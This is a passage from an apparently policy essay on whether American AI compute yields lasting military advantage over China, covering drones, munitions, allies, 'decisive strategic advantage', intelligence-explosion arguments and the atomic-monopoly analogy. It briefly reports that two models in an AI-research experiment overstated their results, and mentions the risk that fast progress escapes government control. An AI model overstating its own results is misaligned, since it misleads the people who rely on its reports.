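Such advantages are hard to keep. Russia has its own specialised software, including Glaz, which extracts a target's coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates how to hit it with artillery. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian officials nevertheless admitted to being one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. That lead is at least twice the average gap between Chinese and American language models, but it did not enable Ukraine to drive out a larger army. Neither country has a frontier laboratory comparable to the American ones, so the war cannot show what a lead in the most advanced AI would do.

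### The limits set by factories

Armies lose enormous numbers of drones, though each may be cheap. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month. Ukrainian officials said the country made more than two million drones in 2024. Grantland and colleagues cite an estimate that 70 to 80 per cent of casualties in the war were linked to drones.

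China dominates the production of drone parts. It makes about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which drone motors need, and more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, according to the International Energy Agency. In October 2024 Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had relied on Chinese batteries. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone for months. American restrictions on chips and Chinese restrictions on parts both deny a rival supplies it needs, but a shortage of batteries would affect an army at war much sooner than a shortage of chips.

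The United States has also struggled to expand its output of older weapons. It made about 14,000 large artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and about 40,000 three years later, still short of its target of 100,000. In war games that CSIS published in 2023, American forces typically used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week of a war over Taiwan. The US Navy's intelligence office has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times America's. Most of that capacity serves commercial shipping, but it would help China repair and replace warships in a long war.

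These figures seriously weaken the claim that chips bring military power. Better targeting makes each missile more useful, but it cannot replace missiles that have run out. Pruet and colleagues warn that a country could invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and grow weaker than rivals that had spent more wisely. A government that funded data centres at the expense of its munitions factories would run that risk.

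Ukraine may be a poor model for a war in the Pacific, however. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres across at its narrowest, far beyond the range of the small drones that have done most of the damage in Ukraine. The weapons that can cross it are fewer and more expensive, so choosing targets well matters more. A short war would also depend mostly on weapons already in service, so industrial capacity of either kind would be less important. AI might eventually make factories more productive and so cut the cost of weapons, as some people expect, but China has more factories in which to use it.

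### What allies depend on

If compute brings military power, most American allies will rely on the United States for AI, as they already do for extended deterrence. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Pruet and colleagues write that if the important advances take far more compute than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will achieve them. Other countries could then "risk military irrelevancy" unless they reached an international agreement.

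Washington can use allies' dependence on American chips more easily than their dependence on American military protection. If the United States abandoned an ally under attack, every other ally would notice. Delaying a chip licence during a trade dispute is much less dramatic, and a government might do it several times without feeling it had broken a promise. The Trump administration wants allies to use American AI and adopt American export controls, but it has not offered them guaranteed access in return.

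Under the November rule, Thailand, a treaty ally, and Singapore, a close security partner, now need American permission for advanced chips. The rule exempts many American-owned companies in both countries. Neighbouring data centres could therefore face different rules depending on who owns them, which gives customers who want a reliable supply a reason to choose the American-owned one. Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

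France is trying to reduce its dependence on the United States. It set up a defence AI agency in 2024, plans to spend €2 billion on military AI by 2030, and has an agreement for the French developer Mistral to supply models to its armed forces. France can also offer European countries nuclear protection that does not depend on Washington. But private American investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024 alone, and Mistral still uses chips designed by Nvidia. €2 billion could buy France a useful degree of independence if small models are enough for most weapons, but not if war comes to depend on the best frontier models.

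Allies also control parts of the supply chain that the United States needs. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This gives Washington a practical reason to defend Taiwan and South Korea and gives their governments some influence over American policy. Taiwan's influence will weaken if the United States learns to make enough advanced chips at home.

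A large American lead could make the promise to defend allies more credible by helping American forces defeat an invasion without nuclear weapons. But this would depend on Washington's willingness to use that lead on an ally's behalf. An ally that doubts that willingness can keep its own stock of chips and run downloaded models, which would keep working after a change in American policy, whereas access to a model rented over the internet could end the same day. The ally could also spend more on shells, drones and coastal missiles, which would be useful whether or not compute turned out to matter.

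### Evidence that compute converts into military advantage

War games could test the planning claim. Two teams of officers would command identical forces, but one would have ten times as much AI compute as the other. If that team won far more often, and kept its advantage when the organisers fed both sides false information, compute would be a military resource in its own right. If the advantage disappeared once both teams had a competent model, adopting AI would matter more than the amount of compute.

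A mobilisation exercise would be almost as useful. The Pentagon could ask a cloud company for a large block of computing capacity without warning and time how long it takes for a headquarters to start using the output on classified data. This would give a first real figure for Compute Mobilization Latency. The department could also check its own records to see whether programmes that use AI heavily get weapons into service sooner or only produce designs that wait longer for testing.

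Export controls provide a natural experiment on whether frontier compute matters to China's armed forces. If it does, military projects that need a lot of it should have slowed since 2022 compared with those that run on small models. Procurement notices might show this, although China could protect its most important military projects by giving them the chips it has. That would leave Chinese companies with fewer chips and hide how much the armed forces depend on frontier compute.

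The most persuasive evidence that industrial capacity in AI becomes military power would be a military capability that the United States fielded because of its compute and that China could not match for several years. A seven-month lead in language models falls well short of that. If China keeps fielding comparable systems within a year or two with about a tenth of the world's compute, the American advantage in chips will have been real but temporary.

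## What it would mean to win

An advantage that lasts only a year or two could still decide the race if there is a finish line and the leader crosses it in time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race needs a definite end, which is why nobody talks about a GDP race. It argues that only a decisive strategic advantage could end an AI race. American officials and companies use "winning" to mean several other things, some of which conflict.

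### Six meanings of winning

Pat Fitch, deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that the most important thing is "to get there first". Fitch thinks a country that quietly used AI to achieve fusion power could "own the economy of the world". President Trump insists that the United States is ahead of everyone and will stay there. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, emphasises size, on the theory that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

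| Meaning | Who uses it | What would show it | Could it be lost again? | Would it deter a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a capability first | Fitch | A convincing demonstration | Others can follow | Only if it yields a weapon the rival knows about |
| Keeping a lead | Trump | Regular comparisons of the best models | Yes, within months | Weakly, since test scores don't show who would win a war |
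| Adopting AI fastest | Hegseth, Danzig | Better results in exercises and combat | Yes, but slowly | Yes, by denial, if the rival sees the results |
| Holding the largest market share | The AI Action Plan | Sales of chips, computing and models | Yes, as customers switch | Hardly, though it gives leverage over customers |
| Gaining a decisive strategic advantage | Aschenbrenner | Nuclear rivals giving way on vital interests | Not under the strictest definition | Yes, and it might also force concessions |
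| Avoiding defeat or catastrophe | Rendall and colleagues | Countries stay independent and people keep control of AI | At any time | Yes, if the country can still retaliate |

Only the last of these is open to both countries at once.

A government can advance one aim while damaging another. Nvidia's approved chip sales to China increased America's market share but helped China narrow the American lead. Washington has never decided which aim matters more, which may explain some of its reversals on export controls.

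It is also unclear who has won when a company makes the breakthrough first. An American laboratory's breakthrough does not automatically belong to the Pentagon, but rivals may assume that it does. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The writers treated a private company's success as an extension of American state power.

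### Decisive and overwhelming advantage

Some definitions of a decisive strategic advantage are stricter than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meant a lead big enough for "complete world domination". The definition Patell and Guest use also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely. Delaney defines the term as having a negligible chance of failing to achieve one's strategic objectives against any adversary.

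Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming strategic advantage, which would let a country achieve its objectives with negligible harm to itself. Suppose the United States could defeat China in any war, but a few Chinese missiles would probably get through. The United States would then have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one. If overthrowing the Chinese government were worth 50 units to the United States, and the expected damage to American cities were 200, winning the war would leave the country much worse off, so China's arsenal would still deter it.

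Delaney adds that even without nuclear retaliation, a confrontation could divert resources from a booming American economy and sacrifice the gains from trade. A decisive advantage in this sense is therefore compatible with nuclear deterrence. People who say AI could break deterrence need to make the stronger claim that the leader could win with losses it would accept.

Both kinds of advantage depend on the size of the gap. Delaney rejects the idea that a country would become supreme by reaching some threshold a week before its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* uses the example of AI progressing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but probably not one at level 29. The leader must also stay in control of its AI. Very fast progress makes a large gap more likely, but also makes it more likely that no government controls the result.

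### How a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI speeds up the development of better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early and influential account of what it would mean for rival states:

1. A laboratory builds a model that can do the work of an AI researcher.
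2. It runs a huge number of copies, which make a decade's worth of improvements in algorithms in a year or less.
3. The resulting superintelligence speeds up other research, including work on weapons.
4. A country that was slightly ahead at the first step is far ahead by the third.

Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage." He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with much better technology routed the Iraqi army within weeks.

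The second step depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each is also one and a half times as hard as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third about 7, so progress accelerates. If each is three times as hard, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

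Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Faster AI progress would make a lead worth more, but would not by itself make it longer. If China reaches every level of AI capability seven months after the United States, it also reaches the level at which AI speeds up research seven months later. If progress were ten times faster than today, that seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at today's pace.

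The lag itself grows only if something slows the follower down at each step. A chip shortage could do this, since automated researchers need computing power to run and to test their ideas. If the follower can copy the leader's work, the lag shrinks.

### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

AI already writes most of the new code at some of the companies that develop it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent by autumn 2025. Google also completed one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier.

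Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more compute and investment.

The two findings are compatible. If writing code takes 30 per cent of the time needed to build a model, and AI makes that part six times faster, the whole project still takes 75 per cent as long as before. The remaining time goes on running experiments, waiting for training to finish and deciding what to try next.

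Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wrote in September that progress had sped up since the summer partly because AI was doing more of the work.

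Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a change since October, or help from AI that matters for each model but doesn't raise the overall pace. The October finding deserves more weight because Google based it on an internal capability index that had risen steadily. But it covers only one company, and much can change in a few weeks at the current rate of releases.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends most on AI's ability to come up with new ideas, which was tested in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker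 evidence of inventiveness.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes sharp disagreement among experts about AI's growing role in research. Some see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others consider it an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The evidence from late 2026 fits an early stage of Aschenbrenner's first step, in which AI does much of a researcher's routine work but people still supply the ideas. It does not yet show AI speeding up research in a way that makes the leader's advantage keep growing.

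### How followers catch up

Leads between American companies have been short. In July 2026, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) described staff who felt one step behind their competitors. Ten weeks later, Google had caught up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the new model 53 points on its intelligence index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class.

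Google has far more computing power than any Chinese laboratory, so its recovery does not prove that China could do the same. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed about seven months behind with roughly a seventh of America's compute. Following is easier than leading, because a follower knows which goals are achievable and can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Any company that sells access to its model gives rivals a chance to do this.

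Theft would let China catch up even faster. *Against racing to AGI* cites a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three. A spy who copied the leader's newest model once a month would keep China within a month of the frontier, however fast the frontier moved.

Secrecy may also fail without spying. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what a cabinet discussed, from secrets about the physical world, which others can discover for themselves. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way to send secret messages without first sharing a key, and academics later invented it independently. A follower's AI might likewise work out the leader's best algorithms.

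However, a stolen model does not come with the data centres to run it. With less compute, China could run fewer copies than the leader, and they would make fewer discoveries before the next theft. The leader could also stop selling its best models and use them only for its own research. Distillation would then become much harder, and the lead could grow without outsiders noticing. AI may also eventually help companies keep spies out.

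### The American atomic monopoly

The United States won the race to build an atomic bomb. It tested its first in July 1945, and no other country had one until August 1949. That four-year lead was clearer and longer than any lead in AI so far, so it is a useful test of what a country gains by being first.

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. It may also have discouraged Stalin from attacking Western Europe or shooting down the planes that supplied West Berlin during the blockade of 1948–49. Nobody knows whether he would otherwise have done either.

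The American nuclear monopoly did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. In September 1945 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, jokingly asked whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argued that Stalin took a harder line partly to show that nobody could intimidate him. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and by the summer of 1949 Mao Zedong's army held Beijing, Nanjing and Shanghai.

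One reason was that the arsenal grew slowly. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Three months later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which ended the American monopoly.

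American leaders also considered giving up their nuclear monopoly. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. One of the 43 works reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same work argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On this reading, a rival is unlikely to sign an AI agreement that preserves the leading country's advantage.

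Soviet spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, helped end the American nuclear monopoly, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that even with security like that at Los Alamos, rivals in AI would be close behind. A laboratory that planned to do its safety work at the last moment would therefore have little time for it.

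The United States built the atomic bomb first and kept its lead for years, but it never had a decisive advantage. The comparison with AI has a weakness, because an atomic bomb cannot help design a better bomb. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would allow more progress than four years of research at the normal pace, and four years was the length of the American nuclear monopoly. But in the 1940s, most of the delay came after the invention, because it took time to produce enough bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. A leader in AI would face a similar delay unless it could also speed up its factories.

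### Losing without a winner

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing to AGI, objects to any talk of winning. According to *Against racing to AGI*, he argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race does harm by creating mistrust and closing off chances to cooperate, even if it never provokes China into racing.

Even if nobody will dominate the world, supporters of racing can reply that a country can still lose. Pruet and colleagues point out that accurate marine clocks, and later steamships and quinine, exposed countries that had once been safe from European navies. British steamships helped defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and Britain took Hong Kong without needing anything close to world domination.

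*Against racing to AGI* partly answers this by arguing that if AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, the countries that fall behind cannot all be dominated and may eventually catch up. China did catch up, but more than a century after its defeats, too late to help the people who lived through them.

The reply is a convincing argument against falling far behind, but a much weaker one for coming first. China in 1839 was decades behind Britain in naval technology and had no equivalent of a nuclear deterrent, so its position was very different from that of a nuclear power seven months behind in AI. A country that wants to avoid defeat needs to stay close to the leader, protect its ability to retaliate and adopt AI competently, and its rival can do all of this too.

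No government knows how far it can safely fall behind. If Washington and Beijing each want a margin of safety, each will try to be ahead, and they may behave as if they were trying to win even if both only want to avoid losing.

### How to tell whether leads are compounding

The most informative number would be the lag in months between the best American and Chinese models, compared with the overall pace of progress. If the lag grew as AI took over more research, the lead would be compounding. A constant lag would also be worrying if progress sped up, because each month would represent a larger gap in capability. If the lag kept shrinking, copying would be closing the gap faster than the leader could widen it.

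Comparisons of public models could miss a lead that a company kept to itself. Companies would therefore have to let outside evaluators test their unreleased models and publish how far the public ones lag behind.

Epoch AI's experiment is worth repeating every few months, each time with a human method too recent for the models to have seen. If AI regularly matched the gain from the human method at a reasonable cost, Aschenbrenner's second step would be much more plausible. Several laboratories could also publish an index like Google's, so that outsiders could see whether progress was accelerating. Realistic break-in tests would show how long a company could stop a rival from stealing its best model.

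Even if a lead in AI were shown to compound, it would not be decisive by itself, because the leader would still have to turn better AI into weapons that could limit nuclear retaliation.
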